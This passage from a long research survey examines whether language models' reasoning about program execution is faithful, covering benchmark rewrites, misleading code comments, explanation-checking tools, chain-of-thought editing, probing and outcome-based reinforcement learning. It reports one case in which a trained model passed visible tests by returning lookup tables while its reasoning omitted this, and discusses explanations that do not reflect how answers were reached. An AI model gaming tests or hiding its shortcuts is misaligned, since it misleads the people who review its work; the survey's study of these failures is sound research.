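    while i < len(nums) - 1:
        n = nums[i]
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
        i += 1
    if len(nums) > i:
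        n = nums[i]
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
    return total
```

Both versions return 6 for [2, 3, 4]. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.2's score fell from 97.1% on the original programs to 29.0% after unrolling, and Gemini 3's fell from 100% to 29.6%. On CRUXEval, GPT-5.2's score fell from 86.0% to 23.0%, and Gemini 3's from 76.8% to 24.4%. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that even the best models depend on the surface form of a program and lack a stable grasp of what it does.

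### How many programs have a loop to unroll?

That conclusion depends on the denominator. The scores are percentages of the distinct programs in each benchmark, but Orvalho and Kwiatkowska could rewrite only programs that contained a suitable statement. A program without a suitable loop has no unrolled version for a model to get right. If the denominator is the whole benchmark, as the wording suggests, that program counts as a failure for every model. The paper doesn't give the number of programs that had a suitable loop, but the LiveCodeBench scores offer a clue:

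| Model | Original programs | After unrolling | Fraction kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 100.0% | 29.6% | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 29.0% | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.6% | 18.4% | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 50.5% | 15.4% | 0.30 |
| SemCoder | 48.0% | 15.2% | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 | 38.6% | 9.4% | 0.24 |
| GraniteCode | 34.9% | 8.4% | 0.24 |
| CodeGemma | 33.2% | 10.9% | 0.33 |
| Mistral | 32.6% | 10.4% | 0.32 |

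After loop unrolling, every model keeps between a quarter and a third of its original score, whether it started at 33% or at 100%. This would happen if about 30% of the programs had a suitable loop and unrolling made little difference. If unrolling confused the models, the strongest and weakest would be unlikely to lose about the same fraction. The fraction kept is also nearly constant on CRUXEval, between 0.25 and 0.32. So GPT-5.2's fall to 29% is probably mostly due to programs that could not be unrolled, and is weak evidence of how well it understands loops. Part of the fall after the other structural rewrites is probably also due to programs that could not be rewritten, since not every program has an `if` with an `else`.

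Renaming is a fairer test because nearly every program has something to rename. GPT-5.2 scored 98.5% after renaming, so at least that share of the programs had a renamed version. Gemini 3 scored 68.1%, so it failed on about 30% of the benchmark even though renamed versions existed. This is hard to explain because all the weaker models improved. One possible cause is Gemini's slowness, since Orvalho and Kwiatkowska limited each conversation to five minutes and the scores don't separate wrong answers from timeouts.

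The improvements also need careful interpretation. In the paper's opening example, Qwen2.5-Coder and SemCoder both fail on a function after the variable `arr` is renamed `eAJMfVcq`, but across the whole benchmark, renaming raised both models' scores by 14 points. Each program had up to two renamed versions, and a model apparently got credit if it was right on either, so some of the gain may come from the second chance. Extra attempts may also explain some of the 36.5% of LiveCodeBench programs that SemCoder got right only after a rewrite, since five rewrites with up to two versions each gave it up to ten more attempts. To show that the rewriting itself helped, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska would have had to ask about the original program ten more times.

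### Misleading names and comments

Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeCrash*, changed programs from the same two benchmarks in ways meant to mislead. They tested 17 models, all now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are the average falls in accuracy, in percentage points, when the models had to give the output directly:

| Change | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|
| Generic names for all functions and variables | 8.2 | 2.4 |
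| Needlessly complicated conditions | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Useless code that has no effect | 3.9 | 8.0 |
| All three together | 15.5 | 13.2 |
| Comments that misdescribe the code | 16.0 | 12.0 |
| The same messages as `print` statements | 15.0 | 12.3 |
| A plausible but false hint about the output, in a comment | 17.8 | 7.1 |

Generic names barely lowered scores on CRUXEval because its functions are already named `f`. On LiveCodeBench, where names describe what functions do, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 17 points. The models were evidently getting part of the answer from the names. The gains after renaming in the other study are consistent with this, because each rewritten program there had only one change and its other names still indicated its purpose.

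Step-by-step reasoning reduced the average accuracy loss caused by false hints from 19.7% to 6.2% of each model's original accuracy. It helped much less against false `print` statements, where the loss fell from 23.6% to 19.6%, because models tended to work the printed messages into their reasoning. Telling the models to ignore comments made almost no difference when they answered directly.

Lam and colleagues also gave the false hints to three reasoning models, with these results on LiveCodeBench:

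| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, false hint | Average reasoning tokens, original | Average reasoning tokens, false hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0% | 79.3% | 240 | 330 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100.0% | 71.6% | 1,084 | 3,767 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8% | 99.2% | 906 | 2,597 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0% | 97.9% | 1,518 | 3,713 |

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ spent more than twice as many tokens and nearly always overcame the hint. o3-mini did worse the more it reasoned, though some of the high-effort failures may be unfinished answers, since at least one response hit the 20,000-token limit. In 4 of 479 cases, QwQ went into a loop. Lam and colleagues describe one in which it calculated the right output, doubted it because of the hint, recalculated several times, and ended by writing "Hmm" more than 12,000 times.

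A false hint in a code comment is like the biased prompts in Turpin's experiments. If the verdict changes to match the comment, the comment influenced it, and a faithful explanation would mention that influence. Apart from a few case studies, Lam and colleagues scored only the outputs, so their results don't show how often the explanations mentioned the hint.

### Changing what the program does

Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, made small edits that change a program's behaviour. They swapped `+` for `-`, `<` for `<=`, `and` for `or`, `continue` for `break`, or one number for another. They kept an edited program only if it ran without error and gave a different output from the original on the same input. When several edits qualified, they chose the one whose program ran the set of lines most similar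 to the original's, so that the new program would be about as hard to follow.

They then measured what they call reversion, which happens when a model reads the edited program but gives the original program's output. In `f` above, changing `n % 2 == 0` to `n % 2 == 1` makes the function add the odd numbers, so it returns 3 for [2, 3, 4]. A model that answers 6, the original output, has reverted, while one that answers 4 has made a different mistake.

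These are results for ordinary list functions, such as sorting and searching, that GPT-4o had written:

| Model | Right on original | Right on edited version | Reverted on edited version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 91.7% | 37.3% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 99.6% | 73.4% | 26.1% |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 80.1% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 0.6% |
| o3-mini | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

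(The last column leaves out programs that return true or false, where any wrong answer would be a reversion.)

Most of the older models' errors were reversions, in which the model recognised a familiar function and gave the result it normally returns, as the models in Gu and colleagues' study did with counterfeits. Yang and colleagues had asked these models to reason step by step, so each reversion also came with an invalid explanation. A model that reverts this often probably got many of the original outputs without following the code, which casts doubt on the 91.7% in the first row.

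On list functions that a script had assembled at random from basic operations, each model scored about the same on the original and edited versions. GPT-4o, for example, got 91.3% and 93.5%. Neither version was familiar, so the models had no usual result to recall. On contest programs, GPT-4o fell from 91.2% on the originals to 77.9% on the edited versions, while o3-mini stayed at 99.9%.

In another experiment, the models saw both versions, without being told that one was an edited copy, and had to predict the output of whichever they were more confident about. On the ordinary list functions, o3-mini chose the original 97.4% of the time, although it could predict either almost perfectly. On the randomly assembled functions, it chose the original about half the time. So o3-mini could apparently still tell which version was more typical, but this no longer affected its predictions. The programs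 were short, and o3-mini dates from January 2025, so reversion on such code is probably rare in current models.

### Questioning a model about its own repair

Researchers can also use both kinds of program edit to test an explanation. Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, built MetaReJ, a tool for detecting errors in models' explanations of their bug fixes. One of their examples is a Java function that returns text from a buffer. When the text is in a single segment, the function returns that segment without checking whether it is null. One repair system correctly explained that the null check was missing. Another claimed that returning the segment was the mistake, and its incorrect patch still passed the available tests.

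MetaReJ checks an explanation as follows:

1. It rewrites the buggy program in many ways. Some versions behave identically and fail the same tests. Others behave differently and fail different tests.
2. It picks five versions of each kind, shows the model its original patch, and asks how to fix each version.
3. It asks the same model whether each new explanation applies to the original program. The answer should be "yes" for the equivalent versions and "no" for the others.
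4. It counts each wrong answer as 1 and each "not sure" as 0.5, and divides the sum by 10. If the result is above 0.5, it flags the original explanation as incorrect.

If a model rejects two explanations from equivalent versions, accepts three from non-equivalent ones and is unsure about one more, the score is 5.5/10 = 0.55, and MetaReJ flags the explanation.

To test the tool, annotators labelled 1,756 explanations from three repair systems and judged 69.3% incorrect. The error rate was 57.1% for the best system, which used GPT-4o, and 87.5% for the worst, which used CodeLlama 13B. Both models are old, so current rates are probably lower.

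On average, 92% of the explanations that MetaReJ flagged were incorrect, but a tool that flagged every explanation would be right 69% of the time. MetaReJ caught 64% of the incorrect explanations. Based on the reported rates, about 72% of the explanations it didn't flag for the CodeLlama system were incorrect, as were about 42% for the GPT-4o system.

The method detects contradictions, so it will miss a model that misunderstands a bug consistently. It may also flag contradictions where there are none. In the Java example, one of the non-equivalent versions changes an unrelated comparison and presumably still lacks the null check. An explanation of how to fix that version could mention the null check, and a model would then be right to say that the explanation applies to the original.

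When Claude Opus 4.5 replaced the repair model as the judge in step 3, the results got worse for all three systems. Nguyen Tung and colleagues designed the tool to expose contradictions in the repair model's own answers, and an outside judge adds its own errors. Even with the original judge, a contradiction is evidence that the explanation is invalid but doesn't show what determined the patch.

### Editing the reasoning

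For evidence on faithfulness, researchers can instead keep the program fixed and edit the model's chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues' four tests cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake, paraphrase it, or replace it with filler. Suppose a model is predicting `f([2, 3, 4])` and writes: "`total` starts at 0. 2 is even, so `total` is 2. 3 is odd, so `total` stays at 2. 4 is even, so `total` is 6." Applied to this text, the tests look like this:

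| Test | What the model reads before it continues | If it answers 6 | If it answers something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | "`total` starts at 0. 2 is even, so `total` is 2." | It didn't need the rest written down | The missing steps mattered |
| False state | The same, then "3 is odd, so `total` is 5." | It ignored the false state or corrected it | If it answers 9, it used the false state |
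| Paraphrase | "The sum begins at zero, the 2 raises it to 2, the 3 adds nothing and the 4 makes it 6." | The meaning was enough | The exact wording mattered, or the paraphrase lost something |
| Filler | A row of dots as long as the original | It didn't need the content | It needed the content |

In the truncation and filler tests, the model has to answer at once. After the false state, it can go on reasoning.

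Paraphrasing reasoning about code is riskier than paraphrasing ordinary text, because a small change of wording can change the claim. For example, "the loop runs up to 3" may or may not include 3. If the model's answer changes, it may be only because the paraphrase changed the meaning.

In the extreme form of the truncation test, the model answers with no reasoning at all, and Lam and colleagues' accuracy figures allow a version of this comparison for code. On their unmodified programs, GPT-4o predicted 68.8% of outputs correctly when it answered directly and 91.8% when it reasoned first, so the reasoning must have changed its answer for at least 23% of the programs. The figure is at least 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and at least 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. In the October 2026 study of checkpoint states, the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's lowest and high reasoning settings implies a figure of about 47%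 or more on short runs. Written reasoning clearly matters for predicting outputs, but GPT-4o was right more than two thirds of the time without it, so when it reasoned about those same programs it could have written steps it didn't need.

The other results, including Lanham and colleagues' own, come from outside programming. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) compared answers with and without reasoning on 100 school mathematics problems. Reasoning changed the answer 54% of the time for GPT-5.2, 44% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26% for Gemini 3 Flash. Mehta calls these rates faithfulness scores, but they measure only whether the model needed the reasoning to reach its answer, so reasoning that turns a right answer into a wrong one also raises the score.

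One of Mehta's results is probably wrong. When Mehta sampled five chains per problem instead of one and took a majority vote, Claude's score rose from 27% to 89%. Mehta scored each chain separately, and voting doesn't alter the chains, so the average should have stayed about the same.

### When the verdict survives a false step

If a model reads "3 is odd, so `total` is 5" and still answers 6, it may have ignored the reasoning. Or it may have noticed the error and used 2 instead without mentioning the change. So if the answer stays the same after a step is corrupted, that doesn't prove the reasoning was irrelevant. Models also make silent corrections when no one has tampered with the reasoning, as with the model that calculated a hypotenuse of 16 and then used 13.

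Combining the tests can partly separate these possibilities. If the model also answers 6 when dots replace the text, it didn't need the text and probably got its answer directly from the program. If dots make it fail but a false state doesn't, it was using the text and correcting the error. The second pattern should be more common on long programs, where a model can't trace the whole run without writing out the steps but can easily redo one of them.

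Code has an advantage here because an interpreter can compute the answer the false state leads to. Setting `total` to 5 before the last pass and running the rest of `f` gives 9. If the model answers 9, it followed the text. Any answer other than 6 or 9 suggests that the edit only confused it. The false state must also change the output, so the test is less useful for functions that return only True or False.

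So the share of answers that stay the same despite a false step is an upper limit on how often the model ignored its reasoning, because some of those answers will be silent corrections. Silent corrections are still a problem for someone reading the text, who sees that `total` is 5 and then an answer that doesn't follow from it. But they are evidence about the edited text, and don't show that the model's original reasoning had no effect on its answer.

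The opposite result, an answer of 9, shows that the text can steer the verdict, but perhaps only when it contains something the model wouldn't have written.

### Measuring what the answer draws on

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, try to measure the role of the reasoning without designing a new edit for every task. They treat a response as a prompt P, a chain of thought C and an answer A, and ask whether information from the prompt reaches the answer through the chain or around it. For code, P would include the program. They require three things of a faithful chain:

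- **Sufficiency.** The chain alone should settle the answer. They measure this as the uncertainty (entropy) of another model that has to answer from the chain alone. If that model is certain of 6, the entropy is 0. If it is torn equally between 6 and 9, the entropy is 1 bit.
- **Completeness.** Given the chain, the prompt should add nothing. One measure hides the prompt from the answer and checks how far the probabilities move. Suppose the model gives 6 a probability of 0.9 and 9 a probability of 0.1, and both become 0.5 once it can't see the program. The distance between the two distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. A complete chain would give 0.
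- **Necessity.** Changing the chain should change the answer. One measure hides the chain instead of the prompt, and here a larger distance is better.

They also measured completeness and necessity from gradients, which show how sensitive the answer is to each part of the text.

One check of the measures used science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. Other models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 in 54.3%. The entropy and gradient measures correctly ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but the necessity measure, which hides the chain, ranked it as less faithful. The completeness measure, which hides the prompt, gave unstable results when the model was nearly certain of its answer, which is common for easy programs. With only two models and one set of questions, the comparison gives weak support even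 for the entropy and gradient measures.

A chain could also do well on all three requirements even if the model had chosen its answer before writing the chain. If a model decides on 6 and then writes a chain that ends "so the function returns 6", the chain is enough to determine the answer, the program adds nothing to it, and changing the last line would probably change the answer. The measures describe how the text leads to the answer, but not how the model came to write the text.

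In one experiment, Jia and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to repair contest programs, and rewarded it for passing tests it could see. The model soon passed nearly all of these but only about a third of the hidden tests, because it often returned a lookup table of the expected outputs instead of fixing the bug. Its chain of thought almost never mentioned the table. This is a more serious mismatch than a wrong program state, because a reviewer who read only the reasoning would think the model had tried to fix the code.

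### Steps that look important

Anyone who reads a chain of thought forms a view of which steps matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, compared such judgments with a direct measurement, using mathematics problems. At each step, they restarted the model 50 times from that point and counted how often it reached the same final answer. A step's importance is the change in that probability when the step is included:

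importance of step = P(same answer | text so far + step) − P(same answer | text so far)

In one solution, two steps suggested that there might be an error and that the model should check its work. One didn't change the probability, while the other, which found a sign error in a coordinate, raised it from about 52% to 94%.

In solutions by a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, only about 2% of steps changed the probability by a clear margin. The readers, which were language models, were bad at finding these steps. Even after they were trained for the task, only 8% to 16% of the steps they rated most highly mattered in solutions that ended in a right answer, compared with 55% to 60% in solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Du and colleagues suggest that mistakes may be easier to spot than the steps that lead to a right answer. If the same is true of code, reading an explanation of a right verdict would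 be a poor way to learn what produced it.

A necessary step can still score zero, though. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression that a strong model can evaluate from any starting point. A wrong value at any step would spoil the result, but no step changes the probability of success, because the model would have got it right anyway. Most traces of short programs are like this. In the trace of `f`, every state is needed to reach 6, but all of them would score zero for a strong model.

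Du and colleagues found that larger models, and models that reason at length, improve mainly because more of their solutions are likely to succeed from the first step. They describe these problems as effectively solved before the response begins, but this goes too far because each restart lets the model write out the rest of its reasoning. A high starting probability shows only that the model can reliably solve the problem, not that it already has the answer.

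### Answers that exist before the text

Researchers have to look inside a model to find out whether it has an answer before it writes anything. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026; not the Chen behind REval) did this in *From Brewing into Resolution* for short Python programs that return a single digit. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers called the hidden state. At every layer, Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier, or probe, to predict the program's output from the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

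A probe can find information that the model never uses, so a second test checked whether the model could use it. This test copied the hidden state into a new prompt that contained the question but not the code, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation. If the model produced the right digit, it could use the information in the hidden state.

In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe could read the correct digit an average of 10.7 layers before the model could use it, a gap of about 38% of the model's depth. The average gap ranged from 24% to 42% across the 16 models tested. Because there are only ten digits, a probe will sometimes be correct by luck at one layer, but the main findings held when the probe had to be correct at two or three layers in a row.

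For programs this simple, the output can therefore be present inside the model before it writes anything. If asked for an explanation, the model can then write one that plays no part in producing the verdict. The experiment can't show how often this happens, because the models answered without writing any reasoning. The result also doesn't carry over to long programs, where accuracy falls steeply without reasoning, which suggests that the answer often isn't present in advance.

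Chen and colleagues wanted to explain why models do worse on unrolled loops, a result they took from Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's benchmark scores. Those scores are weak evidence, but Chen and colleagues built their own pairs of programs, identical except that one used a loop and the other wrote out each pass. A probe could read the right digit from the model's hidden state at about the same depth for both versions. The versions differed in whether and when the model later turned the digit into something it could use. In some runs it never did, and in others it did but lost the digit in later layers. A model can therefore give a wrong verdict on a program even though its hidden state contained the right output.

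## What reinforcement learning on final answers does to execution reasoning

Part of what those experiments detect comes from training. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually uses tasks whose answers a script can check. The model writes several responses to one task, the script scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. When the task is to predict a program's output, the script compares only the model's final answer with the interpreter's output. A response that gives a false program state but the right output therefore earns the full reward.

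### How the reward treats a false step

Several of the studies below use a training method called GRPO, which compares each response with the others in a group that answers the same prompt. The number that decides how hard training pushes a response up or down is its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Take the earlier function `g`, which starts from 10, adds odd numbers and subtracts even ones. For [3, 4, 5], `total` should be 13, 9 and 14 after the three passes, and the function returns 14. Suppose a group has four responses, and a right answer earns 1:

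| Response | Claimed `total` after each pass | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13, 9, 14 | 14 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 13, 10, 14 | 14 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | 13, 9, 14 | 41 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 13, 10, 15 | 15 | 0 | −1 |

Response 2 makes two mistakes that cancel, and training pushes it up as hard as the valid response 1. Response 4 makes only the first of those mistakes, and training pushes it down. Response 3 gets every state right but swaps two digits at the end. Training pushes down its correct steps too, because every word in a response gets the same advantage. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a mistake midway through a run happens to cancel out, so the output is right and a reward based only on the output is given in full.

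In this group, the false claim that `total` becomes 10 gets +1 once and −1 once, so the two effects roughly cancel. Over many groups the claim would get −1 more often than +1, because 10 usually leads to 15 and only a second mistake brings the answer back to 14. So the reward discourages false steps only to the extent that they lead to wrong answers.

If the function ended with `return total > 5`, the four accounts of the run would all give True. The average reward would be 1, every advantage would be 0, and the model would learn nothing from the group. The same happens with exact outputs once a model gets every answer right. This kind of reward then no longer corrects any flaws left in its steps.

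### Exact outputs and yes/no answers

The difference between the two kinds of answer is easier to see on a longer program. Suppose a run takes 20 steps and one wrong step makes the explanation invalid. Suppose also that an invalid explanation still reaches the right answer 2% of the time when the answer is an exact value, and 50% of the time when it is yes or no. (The 2% is a guess, and the right figure depends on the program.)

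| Answer | Average reward, 95% of steps right | Average reward, 99% of steps right | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Yes or no | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.23 |

Improving a model's accuracy on single steps raises its expected reward about twice as much when the answer is an exact value as when it is yes or no. At 95% accuracy per step, about 3% of rewarded responses contain an uncorrected error if the answer is exact, against 47% if it is yes or no. This is why training on long output predictions can improve a model's steps without anyone checking them, while training on correctness or equivalence verdicts gives a much weaker signal for improving them.

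The argument assumes that the model has to go through the steps to get the output. If a model recognises a sorting function and writes down the correct sorted list, it gets full reward for a response that simulates none of the execution. A wrong value in a variable that never affects the result does not lower the reward.

### Output prediction as a training task

Output prediction suits this kind of training because an interpreter can produce unlimited questions with answers that are certain to be correct. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the model writes its own questions by proposing a program and an input. Python runs the program on the input to get the true output, which the same model then tries to predict. The reward is 1 for a correct prediction, −0.5 for a wrong one in the proper format, and −1 for a badly formatted one. In two other tasks, the model has to find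 an input that gives a known output or write a program that fits some examples.

The model also gets a reward for proposing questions, equal to 1 minus its own success rate on them, unless it never succeeds, in which case the reward is zero. For example, a question it answers correctly in two of eight attempts gives a reward of 0.75. Because questions it always or never answers correctly give no reward, training is steered away from groups where every response gets the same reward.

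This training raised Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's average score on code-writing benchmarks from 56.6% to 61.6% and on mathematics benchmarks from 23.9% to 39.1%, although the model saw no mathematics problems in training. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 7B averaged 27.5% on mathematics before training, 32.0% after Zhao and colleagues trained it on output prediction alone, and 38.4% after training on all three tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B, the full method raised the mathematics average only from 3.4% to 6.8%.

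Zhao and colleagues give examples of the trained models' reasoning steps. They describe the models as going through the code and recording intermediate results until they reach the output, but they don't measure how often those results are correct.

In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) first trained models to imitate written explanations of real runs, then used reinforcement learning on about 143,000 examples from contest programming, with a reward of +1 for the right output and −1 for a wrong one. On contest solutions that the models had written themselves, the version of Meta's CWM trained this way correctly predicted 85.0% and 88.6% of outputs on two benchmarks, compared with 57.7% and 68.6% for the official release. Some of that gain must come from the imitation stage.

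Maimon and colleagues trained models to predict outputs only on programs that were correct solutions. A model could therefore earn reward by working out what a program is for and giving the result it ought to produce, the same shortcut that leads models to accept many counterfeits. The test programs were not filtered for correctness, so the shortcut would have lowered the model's score on them. The models could also use their predictions to choose among their own candidate solutions, which improved their results by 2 to 8 percentage points. This would be hard without noticing when code does something other than what its author wanted. Maimon and colleagues would like to use the whole simulation as feedback, not only its final output, partly because it could reveal tests that pass "for incidental reasons". Their first attempts were unstable, and they suspect one cause is the lack of a clear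 way to score a simulation written in prose.

CodeI/O (2025) also uses output prediction, but it trains by imitation instead of reinforcement. A stronger model writes the explanations, and the code is run to check their final answers. Like the reward in reinforcement learning, this check accepts an explanation that gives a false program state but the right output.

### Program states before and after training

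Few studies compare a model's steps before and after reinforcement learning on code, and none seem to compare a large reasoning model with its own base model. The clearest evidence is in Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), *ExecVerify*. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B in several ways and tested each version on REval's four kinds of question, about whether a line runs, what value a variable has, which line runs next and what the function returns.

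| Training | Coverage | State | Path | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 51.7% | 49.7% | 60.3% |
| Reward for answers | 83.2% | 65.1% | 50.4% | 77.3% |
| Imitation, then reward for answers | 84.4% | 67.2% | 51.4% | 82.3% |
| Imitation, then reward for answers and steps | 85.8% | 74.5% | 73.0% | 83.2% |

(The "answers" include inputs that produce a given output.)

State accuracy rose by 13 points without any reward for states, as the argument about exact outputs predicts. Tang and colleagues had also made the pressure to trace programs correctly stronger than usual by keeping only programs that the untrained model got right at most three times in ten, so guesses rarely earned a reward. But output accuracy rose more than state accuracy, and the gap between them grew from 9 points before training to 12 with the reward for answers, and to 15 when imitation came first.

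Path accuracy hardly moved, even though output accuracy rose 17 points. Path accuracy may understate how much better the model got at knowing which line runs next, because some path questions depend on a convention about loops that a reward for outputs doesn't teach. The model in the last row was trained directly on questions about the next line, so its jump to 73.0% may partly reflect practice with the question. Rewarding steps raised output accuracy by less than a point. Qin and colleagues found something similar with their own method, where dropping the reward for steps lowered output accuracy from 81.5% to 80.6%.

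These questions are separate from the model's own explanations, so the experiment with inserted print statements is still the best evidence on states and outputs in one response. According to Qin and colleagues, CodeReasoner, one of the models in that experiment, was rewarded during reinforcement learning only for its format and final answer. If CodeReasoner-7B started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, as seems likely, its training raised accuracy by 12 points on printed values and by 10 on outputs. The minimum share of printed values that were wrong despite a right output barely changed, from 24% to 22%.

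Qin and colleagues score the model's trace directly, by splitting a program into blocks and measuring the share the model completes before its first error. Their training rewards the output only if every recorded state is right, and it raised this score from 14.6% to 55.1% for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. They report the score for the stages of their own method, but not for a model rewarded on outputs alone.

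Even at the higher figure, no more than 55% of the traces can have been fully correct, because a fully correct trace scores 100%. The trained model got at least 76.9% of outputs right on each of the three benchmarks. If both figures come from the same responses, at least a fifth of those responses had a correct output but a trace that failed somewhere. A trace can fail because the model miscopied a line of code, so a failed trace does not always contain a false state.

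### Thinking in code without running it

Some mathematics models write a Python program in the middle of a solution, then write the output they expect from it and carry on, although nothing has run the program. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, call this code reasoning. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did it in 65% of its responses to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time and the rest 28.0%. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the rest, but only 28.0% fits the overall accuracy of 49.4%.)

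Shao and colleagues then trained the model with rewards that had little or nothing to do with being right. One rewarded any response that put an answer in a box, one rewarded answers that matched known wrong ones, and one was a coin toss. After 150 training steps the results were:

| Reward | Accuracy | Responses with code reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.4% | 65% |
| Correct answers | 78.2% | 47% |
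| Any boxed answer | 71.4% | 93% |
| Known wrong answers | 73.6% | 86% |
| Coin toss | 65.0% | 82% |

With longer training, rewards assigned by coin toss raised accuracy by 21.4 points and the share of responses using code reasoning to 95.6%. With correct rewards, code reasoning first rose sharply and then fell as the model's solutions in ordinary language improved. Forcing each of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to begin with a line about using Python raised accuracy by 15 points, so much of the gain from the uninformative rewards probably came from a habit the model already had.

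Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits because GRPO clips, or limits, how far one update can change the probability of a response. The random advantages average out to zero, but Shao and colleagues show that clipping leaves a small net push towards whatever the model was already likely to write. When they removed clipping, the gains from random rewards disappeared, apart from occasional runs that improved by chance.

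Other researchers dispute this account. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes three competing explanations and calls the question open. One is contamination, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that only correct rewards gave steady improvement on newly made calculation problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) argues that the instructions in the prompt can elicit useful behaviour by themselves, which some random updates then reinforce. Any of these would make a rise in accuracy poor evidence that a model's steps had improved. The same doubt applies to the gains in *Absolute Zero*, which were largest for Qwen models. A control group with random rewards would help to settle it.

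When a model predicts a program's output as part of its reasoning, the prediction is unusually easy to check, since anyone can run the program. Shao and colleagues count a response as code reasoning if it contains the word "python", but this measure doesn't show whether the predicted output was right or whether the answer used it. They conclude that the model predicts outputs with relatively high accuracy, based on a handful of printed responses.

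In two of those responses the predicted output is right to the last digit, but neither answer depends on it. In one, the model found the polar coordinates of a point before it wrote a program to confirm them. In the other, it predicted that a program for the distance between two points would print 10.816653826391969, then derived the exact answer, 3√13, by algebra. A third response did depend on the program, and its answer was wrong because the model gave 4323 as the base-6 form of 999 instead of 4343.

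A model with 7 billion parameters that writes fifteen correct decimal places may well be recalling them. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an Interconnects post by one of the paper's authors, reports that in a similar numerical test without code execution, the much stronger o3 got about eight decimal places right and OLMo 32B failed at the fourth.

The rise in code reasoning therefore means more steps of unknown validity. It also isn't a general effect of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, did worse with code than without it, and *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that correct rewards reduced its use of code on logic puzzles, while random and format rewards had no significant effect. Most of the Llama models that Shao and colleagues tested never wrote code before training, and training didn't make them write it regularly.

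### False states that the model repairs

A long chain of thought can contain a false claim about the program's state and still reach the verdict by valid steps. For `g`, a model might write: "4 is even, so `total` becomes 10. Wait, 13 − 4 is 9. Then 5 is odd, so `total` becomes 14." A replay script that reports the earliest false claim would flag the 10. The 10 would also fail a strict requirement that every claim be true, although the model corrected it and the verdict doesn't depend on it.

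A reward for the final answer is the same for this response as for one with no slip, so training can reinforce checking work as well as avoiding mistakes. Suppose again that a model gets 95% of steps right at the first attempt on a program with 20 steps, so that about 36% of its chains contain no false state. If training taught it to catch and repair half of its errors, the share of chains that reach the output without an uncorrected error would rise from 36% to 60%. But 64% of the chains would still contain a false state, and anyone counting errors would conclude that the model's reasoning hadn't improved.

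A fairer error count would score the last claim in a chain about each point in the program's execution, and list repaired errors separately. This method is also imperfect, because a model can abandon a correct value, as QwQ nearly did when a false hint made it doubt its own calculation. Silent corrections are even harder to handle, because they leave no later claim to score. The count matters most for chains that end in the right output, since failed chains contain at least one unrepaired error.

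A reasoning step can look like an error without making a false claim about the program. *Absolute Zero* prints a response in which the model has to find an input that makes a function return 1. It tries an input, works out that the function would return nothing, and notes the mismatch. After several such attempts, it finds an input that works. The rejected inputs are guesses, and the model's account of what the function does with them can be true. Zhao and colleagues found that responses lengthened most on this task during training because the model learned to keep trying. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026) looks for such patterns by treating a chain of reasoning as a sequence of actions and identifying sequences associated with valid or invalid reasoning.

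Qin and colleagues' reward, by contrast, gives no credit for any block after a wrong one, so a model gains nothing by recovering from a mistake. This makes traces easy to check, but it trains away a skill that models need on programs too long to get right the first time.

All of this assumes that the model writes down its reasoning, which a reward for final answers doesn't require. In the checkpoint study, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted nearly half of the short-run outputs with its reasoning at the lowest setting, so a short explanation without errors may leave out most of the work that produced the verdict.

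## Training on recorded execution traces

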